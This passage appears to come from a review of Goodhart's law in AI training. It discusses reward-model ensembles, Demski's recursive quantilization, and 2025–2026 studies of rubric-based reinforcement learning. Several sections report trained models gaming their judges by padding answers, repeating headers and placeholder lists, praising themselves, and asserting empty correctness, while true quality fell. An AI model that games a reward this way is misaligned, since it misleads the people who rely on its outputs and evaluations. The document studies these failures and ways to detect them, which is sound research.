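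Suppose free sedatives have the highest survey forecast, at 10, and doing nothing scores 0 on both U and V. The sedatives' V is their forecast plus a correction that is equally likely to be −20, −5, +5 or +20, so it averages 10 and the agent chooses them. If the agent is told that maximizing the survey is worse than doing nothing, the correction can only be −20. The sedatives' V is then −10, and the agent no longer chooses them (own calculation).

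A reader of the post objects that the agent will find another policy with a very high proxy score and the same kind of flaw. Suppose free alcohol has a forecast of 9 and a sound program has a forecast of 4. If the corrections for alcohol and sedatives are unrelated, the agent learns nothing about alcohol by ruling out sedatives, and it will choose alcohol over the program. If the two corrections are known to be the same, alcohol's V is −11 and the agent will choose the program, provided the program's own correction averages zero (own calculations). So the agent needs to know which policies resemble one another in the ways that matter, and it can't learn this just from being told that Goodhart's law applies. Armstrong himself says that the effect is not enough to arrive at a good objective and that the agent will need other information.

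An agent also can't tell when to stop just from knowing that Goodhart's law applies. That depends on how many resources are still unused, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. Another reader makes this point and also asks how an agent that knows only the proxy could form a view about W.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong, questions whether the agent's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that things it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They may not be, even though an agent that applies Bayes's rule has no errors left that it could predict from its own prior. One commenter on the reply agrees that Armstrong's solution can't by itself fix the regressional or extremal variants of Goodhart's law, but defends some of his suggestions for the causal variant.

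Armstrong has shown that designers gain by writing down the doubts they can, and the gain, from 71 to 122, is large. Yudkowsky's argument is about the doubts they didn't have. In his terms, U plus its correction is a better formal target, but any mistake in the correction becomes part of T.

### Asking several reward models

Designers who can't list their doubts could try to measure them by training several reward models and treating disagreement among the models as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, both labeling the training data and scoring the final answers. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

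They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When they used the combined score to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules kept improving the gold score, while the plain average eventually lowered it if the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

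This result was encouraging, but the experiment left out one of the two gaps. The gold model defined both the reward models' training target and the measure of success, so T and V were the same, and the ensemble only had to handle errors in estimating T.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models separately on general text, then made five separately fine-tuned reward models from each. The resulting 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but on the two preference tasks, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles with varied pretraining did better than ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning. In one summarization test, they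 beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the less varied ensembles and 85% for single models.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for tricks that every member scored too highly, and found five. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the human data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Because the members agreed in these cases, a penalty for disagreement would have had little effect.

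Human raters hadn't favored the lists, which were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, yet the models had all extrapolated from the same data in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimization pushes answers. So even errors in estimating T can be shared across the models in an ensemble.

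More recent language models have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics without showing it the answers. Its reward was based on the probability that an evaluator model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

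Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, each from a different developer. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found empty patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test a penalty for disagreement among the evaluators. Such a penalty might have delayed the collapse, but it couldn't have prevented a collapse based on tricks that all four accepted.

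### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

If three judges score an answer 7, 8 and 9, its true quality may be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or 3, with errors of +4, +5 and +6. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this ambiguity is general, because subtracting any amount from an answer's true quality and adding it to every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. No calculation that uses only the scores can therefore detect an error that all the judges share.

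Low disagreement can even be a bad sign. Suppose each of four judges has an error variance of 1 and no fixed bias. The table shows the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the four scores around their average, and the error variance of that average (own calculations from Afrin and Shihab's formulas).

| Correlation between errors | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
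| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

Each row adds up to 1, so for judges of a given accuracy, less disagreement means a less reliable average. A developer who sees the judges converge can't tell from this alone whether they have become more accurate or just more alike.

Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. That figure may be too pessimistic, because they had to measure errors against another AI judge, and they show that random mistakes by this reference judge look exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. Using two reference judges would solve this if their mistakes were unrelated, but the two in the study ranked answers to open-ended questions in partly opposite orders (a correlation of −0.21).

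They also ran a test with known answers. A very small model wrote up to 32 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and five judges scored them to pick one. At least one of the 32 was right for 37% of the 120 test problems. Picking by the average of the five scores gave a right solution for 10% of the problems, and a rule that penalized disagreement between judges gave one for 11%, but this difference is too small to be meaningful. Five judges did about three percentage points better than one and were much less prone to overrate the answer they picked. Only 3% of the small model's attempts were right, so the comparison may turn out differently with stronger models.

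The proof doesn't rule out using evidence from outside the panel. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, telling the evaluator the right answer for 10% of the training questions kept accuracy stable, and 1% was nearly as good. The model being trained couldn't tell which questions these were. Certifying that a panel is safe may need far more data. Afrin and Shihab devised a statistical bound on how much a panel's errors can mislead a search, but with 80 pairs of answers the bound was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

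The health department has no goals whose V is already known, unlike school mathematics, where someone can look up the answers. Its outside evidence would therefore have to come from slower and cruder checks, such as the register of deaths.

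## Agents that learn how to judge as well as what to value

An agent that estimates its objective still relies on something its designers fixed in advance, such as the formal target, the prior or the rule for interpreting feedback. If that part is wrong, more learning won't correct it. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) proposes that no such part should be final, and that people should be able to correct what the system values, how it learns values, and how it interprets their corrections.

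Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behavior, or what people mean by "should". In a companion essay, *Normativity* (2020), he argues that what someone should do depends on their goals, their beliefs, and how to turn these into a decision. People are unsure about all three, and about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. He describes this as a regress of uncertainty rather than of justification. The aim is to manage doubt at every level rather than to find a criterion beyond doubt.

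### Learning correct language

Demski's main example is how children learn a language. Adults make mistakes when they speak, so a child who copied everything would learn the mistakes too. Adults also correct children, sometimes wrongly. They can state some rules of grammar, but these rules have exceptions, and linguists still can't list them all. Speech, corrections and rules are all evidence of correct usage, but none defines it. Nearly every child learns the language anyway, and some end up using it better than their teachers.

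The health department's officials could teach an agent in the same three ways, through their past decisions, their verdicts on new proposals, and written rules such as "raise the survey score". The survey would then be only one piece of evidence about V. If the officials gave proper weight to very frail people in some of their verdicts, the agent could learn from those verdicts that the rule has exceptions.

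Jérémy, who reviewed Demski's proposal in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects that language has no single standard of correctness, since journalists and novelists treat facts differently. A system that outdid people would therefore be better at many separate tasks, not closer to one ideal. Demski's point about evidence still holds, because a child can learn the norms of both news and fiction without a perfect guide to either. But the objection matters if officials disagree because they apply different standards, since an agent that treated their disagreement as noise around one right answer would misunderstand them.

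### What the system has to be able to do

Demski lists nine requirements. One uses the term *loss function*, which is a formula that scores how bad a result is. A learning system is designed to make that score as low as possible.

- *No perfect feedback*: the system can learn even though any piece of feedback may be wrong.
- *Uncertain feedback*: people can give feedback without being sure of it.
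- *Reinterpretable feedback*: the system can change its mind about what a piece of feedback meant.
- *No perfect loss function*: the system doesn't need a formula, at any level, that is safe to optimize fully.
- *Learning at all levels*: the system learns values, how to learn values, how to learn that, and so on.
- *Between-level sharing*: what it learns at one level informs the others.
- *Process-level feedback*: people can criticize how the system reached an answer, as well as the answer itself.
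- *Whole-process feedback*: every part of the system that can adapt is open to such criticism.
- *Learned generalization of process feedback*: after people reject one way of reasoning, the system becomes wary of similar ones.

An official who thinks a program is good but isn't certain could tell an agent so in at least two ways. She could tell the agent to set the probability that the program is good to 90%, whatever it believed before. Or she could tell it only how strong her evidence is, for example that she is nine times as likely to call a program good when it is good as when it is bad. An agent that started at 50% would then move to 90%, but one that had reasons for doubt and started at 10% would move only to 50% (own calculation). Demski prefers the second method because the official doesn't have to know what the final probability should be.

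Neither method helps if the agent has misunderstood her. People who call a plan "weird" may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad. An official's verdicts may be less reliable just before lunch, and the agent should be able to discover this and give those verdicts less weight. But if the agent learns what feedback means, the designers can no longer write a fixed formula for learning from it.

The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose an agent gives four rules for judging health goals a probability of 25% each. Two of the rules ignore deaths, and the officials reject one of these. If the agent deletes that rule and rescales the rest, the other rule that ignores deaths rises from 25% to 33% (own calculation), although the officials would want it to fall. A separate overseer could learn to recognize bad rules, but the whole-process requirement means that people must be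 able to correct the overseer too.

### Why the levels have to share what they learn

Designers who can't write down V can have the agent learn it, but then they must specify how it learns. They can have it learn that too, but then they must specify this second kind of learning. Demski thinks each step gains something, even though the same problem always recurs one level up. He therefore wants a single learner that covers every level.

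People will give feedback about only a finite number of levels. If the system learned each level separately, it would learn nothing about the levels above those. It would then have no basis for choosing how to learn at the highest level that received feedback, and this uncertainty would affect the levels below.

Some lessons apply at many levels. Demski's example is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Another might be to discount advice from people who stand to gain from it. That rule applies to an agency that praises its own program, an official who recommends trusting that agency, and a consultant who advises on which officials to trust.

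Sharing helps only to the extent that the levels are alike. Suppose the right answer at each level is the sum of a part common to all levels and an independent part specific to that level, both normally distributed, and people have taught the system the right answers at three levels. If the two parts have equal variance, this teaching removes 38% of the variance in the right answer at every other level. If the common part has ten times the variance of the specific part, it removes 88%, and if there is no common part, it removes nothing (own calculations). Trammell's first convergence theorem makes the stronger assumption that the correct rule is the same at every level.

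### Choosing at random from the best options

If no loss function is safe to optimize fully, the system needs a way to optimize less. Demski uses *quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market. If the system maximizes expected winnings and its objective doesn't mention market crashes, it may cause one by accident.

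A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of options, such as the proposals the health department's staff would normally write. It ranks the options by the proxy U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random.

This limits how much harm the errors in U can do. Let p(a) be the probability of option a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its cost in ways that U ignores, which is never negative. The options in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It never picks the other options. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, and

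expected cost ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a).

The last sum is the expected cost of picking at random from the trusted distribution. If q = 0.1, quantilizing can raise the expected cost at most tenfold. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the staff's proposals would be disastrous. Even if every disastrous proposal had an excellent survey forecast, the quantilizer would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one. A department that always chose the proposal with the highest forecast might pick a disastrous one every time.

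The table shows how the risk and the average score change with q if the scores are normally distributed (own calculations).

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10% |

Each tenfold reduction in q multiplies the possible risk by ten but adds less to the score than the one before.

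The bound fails if U can also leave out benefits. Suppose half the staff's proposals have a hidden cost of 1 and half have a hidden benefit of 1. The average hidden cost is zero, so the bound of ten times the average is also zero, but the top tenth could consist entirely of harmful proposals. *When to use quantilization* notes that the ordinary guarantee applies when the unstated part of the objective is never positive. The post also assumes that people may forget to penalize some failures, but will remember to penalize the ones they often commit themselves.

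That second assumption may not hold for the health department. If the staff's ordinary proposals already neglect very frail people, the expected harm is high before any optimization, and a limit of ten times that harm offers little protection. Quantilization is better suited to preventing disasters that the staff would hardly ever cause.

### Letting the system choose its own standards

An ordinary quantilizer gets U, the trusted distribution and q from people, who may be wrong about any of them. In Demski's *recursive quantilization*, the system chooses these by quantilization too. Each candidate is a package that contains an answer to the original question (such as which health goal to adopt), a method for scoring other packages, a trusted distribution of packages, and a value for q. The system draws three packages at random and takes the scoring method from one, the distribution from another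 and q from the third. It uses these to select a new package. It repeats this many times to build a new collection of packages, which the next round draws from.

The process is complete when another round would not change the mix of packages. Many mixes may have this property, and some would be useless or dangerous. The result depends on the starting mix, so the system treats people's feedback as evidence about which starting mix to use.

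Demski thinks this design learns well at all levels and copes well without a perfect loss function, but seriously fails to make feedback reinterpretable. Someone has to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the probabilities, and that translation stays fixed even if the system later learns that the person meant something else.

He also came to think that it fails on whole-process feedback. A bad package in the starting mix could select innocent-looking successors with hidden flaws and then disappear, so feedback on the final packages would not reach it. People could penalize the bad package directly, but the system would not learn to avoid similar ones.

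In December 2020 Demski published a revised design, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, meant to fix both failures. The candidates are now question-answering systems, and people can ask them for a scoring rule or a trusted distribution as well as a health goal. Every scoring rule can use all the feedback people have given, including feedback on how a candidate reasons. People write the first rule, which interprets feedback literally. The candidates supply the later rules, which should interpret it better. If an official calls a proposal "weird", the first round might count this against the proposal, while a later round could treat the word as meaning "unusual", as she intended.

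Demski wanted a system that could reinterpret anything people told it but could never ignore them entirely. In the revised design, people's literal feedback always shapes the first round, so people can eliminate candidates that would dismiss their feedback. The final result can still reflect a more sophisticated interpretation of what they said.

This works in theory, where all the feedback is available at the start. In practice, people would watch the system and add feedback as they went. After several rounds, the system might be so sure they were mistaken that it ignored further feedback. Demski suggests restarting training from scratch often in the early stages, with all the new feedback included.

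### Risk that grows with each round

Repeated quantilization can still compound the risk of catastrophe in the revised design, which made Demski doubt whether quantilizers were the right place to start. If the trusted distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, one round can raise it to as much as c/q, a second round that builds on the first can raise it to c/q², and so on. With c at 1 in 10,000 and q = 0.1, the bound reaches 100% after four rounds (own calculation) and no longer limits the risk.

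The actual risk could be much lower if each round got better at detecting catastrophes. Demski suggests that the process might continue only if each new candidate at least halves the risk. If the first round carried a 0.1% risk and each later round half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 0.2% (own calculation). But earlier candidates have to estimate the risk of later ones, so a single bad estimate could undo the guarantee.

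A second difficulty concerns the trusted distribution. Good question-answering systems are presumably very rare among random ones, so q has to be tiny to find one, and there may be many systems with coherent but wrong values. If one random system in a million were good enough and one in 100,000 were dangerously wrong, c would be ten times q (own example), and the bound would again be useless. Demski considers searching only among small changes to a system that is already good. This requires a measure of similarity that accounts for delayed effects, because a changed system could give nearly the same answers as before and still choose a successor with the opposite values.

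### Whether people can teach methods of judgment

The AI researcher Rohin Shah doubts that people can give good feedback about methods at high levels. When they think abstractly, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. The health department's officials, for example, approved the average survey score as a method, though most of them would have questioned it if it had ranked a program for frail people below doing nothing.

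Demski agrees that this is a significant barrier. In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he tells Shah that the system must be able to use feedback at any level but doesn't need it at every level. Shah asks whether five levels would then be enough if people could not give feedback at the sixth. Demski answers that people may struggle there only because they can't keep so many levels in mind. He wants the system to reason as if it had received the feedback they would have given with a better memory. But he acknowledges that the most obvious way to extend people's judgments to higher levels would also copy their ineptitude, so the system would first have to learn which of their habits they endorse.

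Shah also questions whether designers need to go this far. They could use a simple, fixed rule for interpreting feedback and still end up with an agent whose understanding of people is more accurate than the rule. A common rule assumes that people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes, much like the formula for Alice's choice of reward. Demski thinks such a rule would cause a very capable system to make serious mistakes. If 70% of people get a statistical trick question wrong, the rule implies that they prefer the wrong answer.

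Shah accepts that any fixed rule may fail at some level of capability. He prefers methods whose failures people can notice and fix before they build the next system. For example, an agent could act only in situations on an approved list and fall back on a safe default elsewhere, and its developers would extend the list over time. Demski worries that developers may underestimate how capable a system is and so use checks that are too weak for it.

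Shah's approach seems more practical if failures show up early and do limited damage. It would not have helped the health department with the survey, because the failure there looked like success. Someone would still have had to question the method, and Demski's design at least allows for that.

### The starting point and the framework

A reader of *Learning Normativity* comments that the proposal may not achieve much unless the starting point is benign in quite a strong sense. Demski agrees that the starting point matters a great deal. He hopes for a *basin of attraction*, a range of starting points from which each round improves on the last.

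In a toy model, a system's standards begin with some error, and each round of self-correction produces a new error equal to five times the square of the old one. An initial error of 0.15 falls to 0.11, then 0.06, then 0.02, while an initial error of 0.25 grows to 0.31, then 0.49, then 1.19 (own calculations). More rounds reduce the error if it starts below 0.2 and increase it if it starts above 0.2. People who don't know the initial error can't tell in advance which will happen.

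Jérémy adds that systems that examine themselves may reach different conclusions about feedback and norms. Demski himself warns against accepting a result just because another round wouldn't change it. He wants its consistency to come from deliberation close enough to human deliberation, but people would have to judge how close is enough.

In another objection, Bunthut, a commenter on *Normativity*, points out that Demski's process needs a formal framework that it can't revise. If it could revise everything, no standard of rationality would constrain it. Demski compares the framework to a computer, whose hardware doesn't change but places few limits on the programs it can run. He contrasts this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program and favors short ones. It can learn almost any pattern, but it can't learn a better way to choose among programs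 than Bayes's rule. Demski wants something more flexible than Solomonoff induction but less open-ended than a bare computer.

Demski's comparison shows that a fixed framework doesn't have to dictate many conclusions. But a framework that dictates few conclusions also does little to stop a system that starts badly. The fewer assumptions he builds in, the more the outcome depends on the starting point and on people's feedback.

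### Treating feedback as a message

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, describes a different approach in the comments on *Learning Normativity*. The system would assume that people are trying to tell it something and consider why they chose that message over others. His example is Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word hint for several words. "Blue" could point to "sky" and "sapphire" or to "sky" and "water". But a player who meant "sky" and "water" would probably have said something like "weather", so "sky" and "sapphire" are more likely.

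Suppose the two pairs are equally likely at first. A speaker who means "sapphire" always says "blue", while one who means "water" says it only 10% of the time. A listener who hears "blue" should then be 91% confident that the speaker means "sapphire" (own calculation). The speaker also chooses a hint by predicting how the listener will reason, so each models the other. As in Demski's design, this endless series of levels reduces to finding a stable point.

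Because people choose messages imperfectly, Wentworth would have the system use a rough model of what the person *thinks* the message will convey. This could help with the survey. Inverse reward design assumes that officials who had considered frail people and still chose the survey don't care much about them. A system with a good model of the officials could instead recognize that they hadn't noticed how deaths change the average. It would then treat the survey as a clumsy attempt to say "help people live longer, healthier lives". Wentworth suggests the system could even read its own source code as a message, and so recognize a programming error as something its designers didn't intend.

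Demski concedes that his own design lacks such an account of communication, and that Wentworth's idea makes some progress on reinterpretable feedback. But he objects that it builds in one model of communication, which the system may never be able to move beyond. He would rather work out how a system can learn at every level and then teach it about communication. Wentworth largely agrees with the criticism. His approach relies on the system improving on its first model of communication, and he says there is essentially no theory showing that it would.

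Recursive quantilization lacks a comparable theory too. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* may be the closest formal result. It extends quantilization to repeated decisions, assuming that the costs of different decisions are independent, and gives an efficient way to compute the policy. It does not address a system that chooses the standards for its own next round. Demski's series on the subject, *Pointing at Normativity*, has continued with essays on meaning, agency and feedback. Nobody appears to have published a proof that recursive quantilization is safe or an experiment that tests it, though work on an idea from an online forum is easy to miss.

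## Written rubrics and AI judges as training objectives

Recursive quantilization is still only a design, but developers already train language models on criteria written in plain language. The criteria usually stay fixed during training, and another AI model applies them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show how this arrangement can fail, although most also use AI models to measure the failure.

### From what developers want to what the model writes

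During training, software can often check a model's answers in mathematics and programming, but not its medical advice or its explanations of a research field. For these, developers use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, and an AI *judge* that marks each criterion as met or unmet. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) stresses that rubrics are ordinary text, so ambiguous wording affects training.

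If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric on anemia in pregnancy gives 5 points for explaining that plasma increases more than red blood cells, 2 for advising the reader to see a doctor, and 1 for making no false statements. An answer that meets the first two criteria but contains a false claim scores 0.88. An accurate answer that never mentions a doctor scores 0.75 (own example).

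In a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score above average more likely. The chain runs from what developers want (V) to the rubric, the judge's verdicts, the reward (the proxy U), and then the model's behavior. An AI model often writes the rubric too. RubricHub, for example, is a large collection of training rubrics generated automatically from reference answers.

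*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that a single overall score is bound to fail as a training signal, and that rubrics do better because they keep the feedback on each criterion separate. Developers can read each verdict, but the formula above combines them into a single number before training uses them, so a model can still make up for a false claim by mentioning a doctor.

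### A score that rises while quality falls

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when developers optimize against a learned reward model for too long. They tracked a separate "gold" reward that stood in for true quality. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the gold reward rose and then declined as optimization continued.

Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded Qwen's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini's score had reached 72%, but Sonnet's had fallen. In a similar run on science questions, Sonnet's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46%. Late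 in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran up to the length limit.

If GPT-4o-mini were consistently more generous, that could explain a gap between the judges' scores, but not why Sonnet's score fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Sonnet's errors may have changed as the answers changed. However, the placeholder lists make it more likely that the answers actually got worse.

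### When the judge misapplies the rubric

The decline could come from a judge that misapplies the rubric or from a rubric that omits something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,800 science questions. For each field, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

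A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but had no influence on training. On answers from the original model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the judge's errors by having the panel score the same answers with the same rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score in medicine rose only from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the reward and the panel's score stayed close together.

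The medical runs showed a similar result on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 19% of the gain (own calculation from the paper's scores; the paper's text gives 25%). With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the score ended at 0.316, close to its peak.

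Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

A judge's random mistakes alone can make these percentages high. If a model never changed, its answers met 30% of the criteria, and the judge made random mistakes on 10% of criteria at each check, then 70% of the newly credited criteria would be unmet, because only a mistake at one of the two checks could make a criterion newly credited (own calculation). Part of the rise in the percentage with GPT-4o-mini may therefore mean only that real improvement had slowed. It is more telling that GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising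 after the panel's had stopped.

Among 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the judge had accepted part of a compound requirement in 36% of cases, treated something unstated as stated in 35%, and accepted a related point instead of the required one in 29%. The most common single mistake was passing an "A and B" criterion when the answer contained only one of the two, even though judges were instructed to require every part.

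GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues see this as a sign that checking rubrics has fundamental limits. The similarity may also come from the rubrics, since both judges had to apply the same compound criteria. Developers could test this by splitting each compound criterion into separate ones.

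### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubrics by having the panel's models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, both with and without the rubric. They did this in detail for the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

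| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger training judge reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. These four figures appear to come from GPT-5.4's ratings alone, since the full panel put the medical decline with GPT-OSS-120B at 1.02. The rubric is not the only cause of the remaining decline, because GPT-OSS-120B still made some mistakes in applying it.

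The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria for including a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for accuracy or the absence of something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose by 14.9 percentage points in the first group and fell by 2 points in the second. After weighting, the gain raised the score nearly 80 times as much as the loss lowered it (own calculation). Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. This resembles the theorems on omitted features, except that the rubrics included accuracy but gave it very little weight.

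Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence for this explanation is correlational. A direct test would be to train the same model again with more weight on accuracy and see whether the decline shrinks.

Training with rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training experiment that split 402 instruction-following prompts into training and validation sets, with about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt. Validation answers became 33% shorter, and the number that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. The task and the criteria may therefore matter more than whether a rubric is used.

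The comparison without the rubric also had criteria. The judges had to rate five named qualities, including conciseness, and count false claims. An answer with one or two errors would get about 5 for factual correctness, and an answer with five or more would get 1, so a longer answer can lose points even if the same share of its claims is true. Meeting more of the criteria that asked for content was associated with more false claims in total, but had almost no relation to the *share* of claims that were false. A patient might still be worse off with three errors in a long answer than with one in a short answer, but someone who wants a thorough explanation might reasonably prefer the long one.

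Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

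The method can't detect a criterion missing from the rubric, because it uses the rubric as its standard for a good answer. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Which biases training finds first

An ordinary judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces one known bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. Another checked for a particular feature, such as certain words, and added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had it. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B, and the model in training was Qwen3-4B. The researchers therefore knew which part of the reward had nothing to do with quality.

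Wang and colleagues tried four biases, toward certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a rigid format, on each of two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. It never exploited the bias toward blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the bias toward a rigid format on HealthBench. They suspect that these features were too rare there for the model to learn that they earned the bonus.

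The table shows how closely the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps and when exploitation began. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

| Tasks | Bias toward | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
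| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of tasks, the model exploited a bias sooner if the feature was more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces the feature when it rewards good answers that contain it, so the feature soon becomes common enough for the bonus to drive further increases. This explanation fits all six runs, but that is a small sample, and the odds ratio may reflect something else about each bias.

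Exploitation spread faster when the feature was easier to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time with words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format. The format also spread more slowly than the others once the model had started to use it. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on the speed of spread.

A bias that the model discovers late can still do the most damage. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. The runs with biases toward words and blessings lost most of that gain, ending at 44.4 and 43.2. The self-praise run ended at 36.1, below the score before training.

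Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the point where exploitation begins, without seeing the separate bonus. The best version placed that point inside the reference range in four of the six runs and within six steps of it in the other two. A simpler monitor that examined each step on its own missed three runs. A single answer may look fluent and helpful, so the problem is visible only when someone compares early answers with late ones.

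### Judges that rarely reject anything

Experiments with planted biases show what training can do with a judge's flaw, but they don't measure how flawed ordinary judges are. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with human experts on a task from high-school programming courses. Language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs, and experts labeled the feedback from six of those models as valid or invalid. Fourteen models then judged the same feedback.

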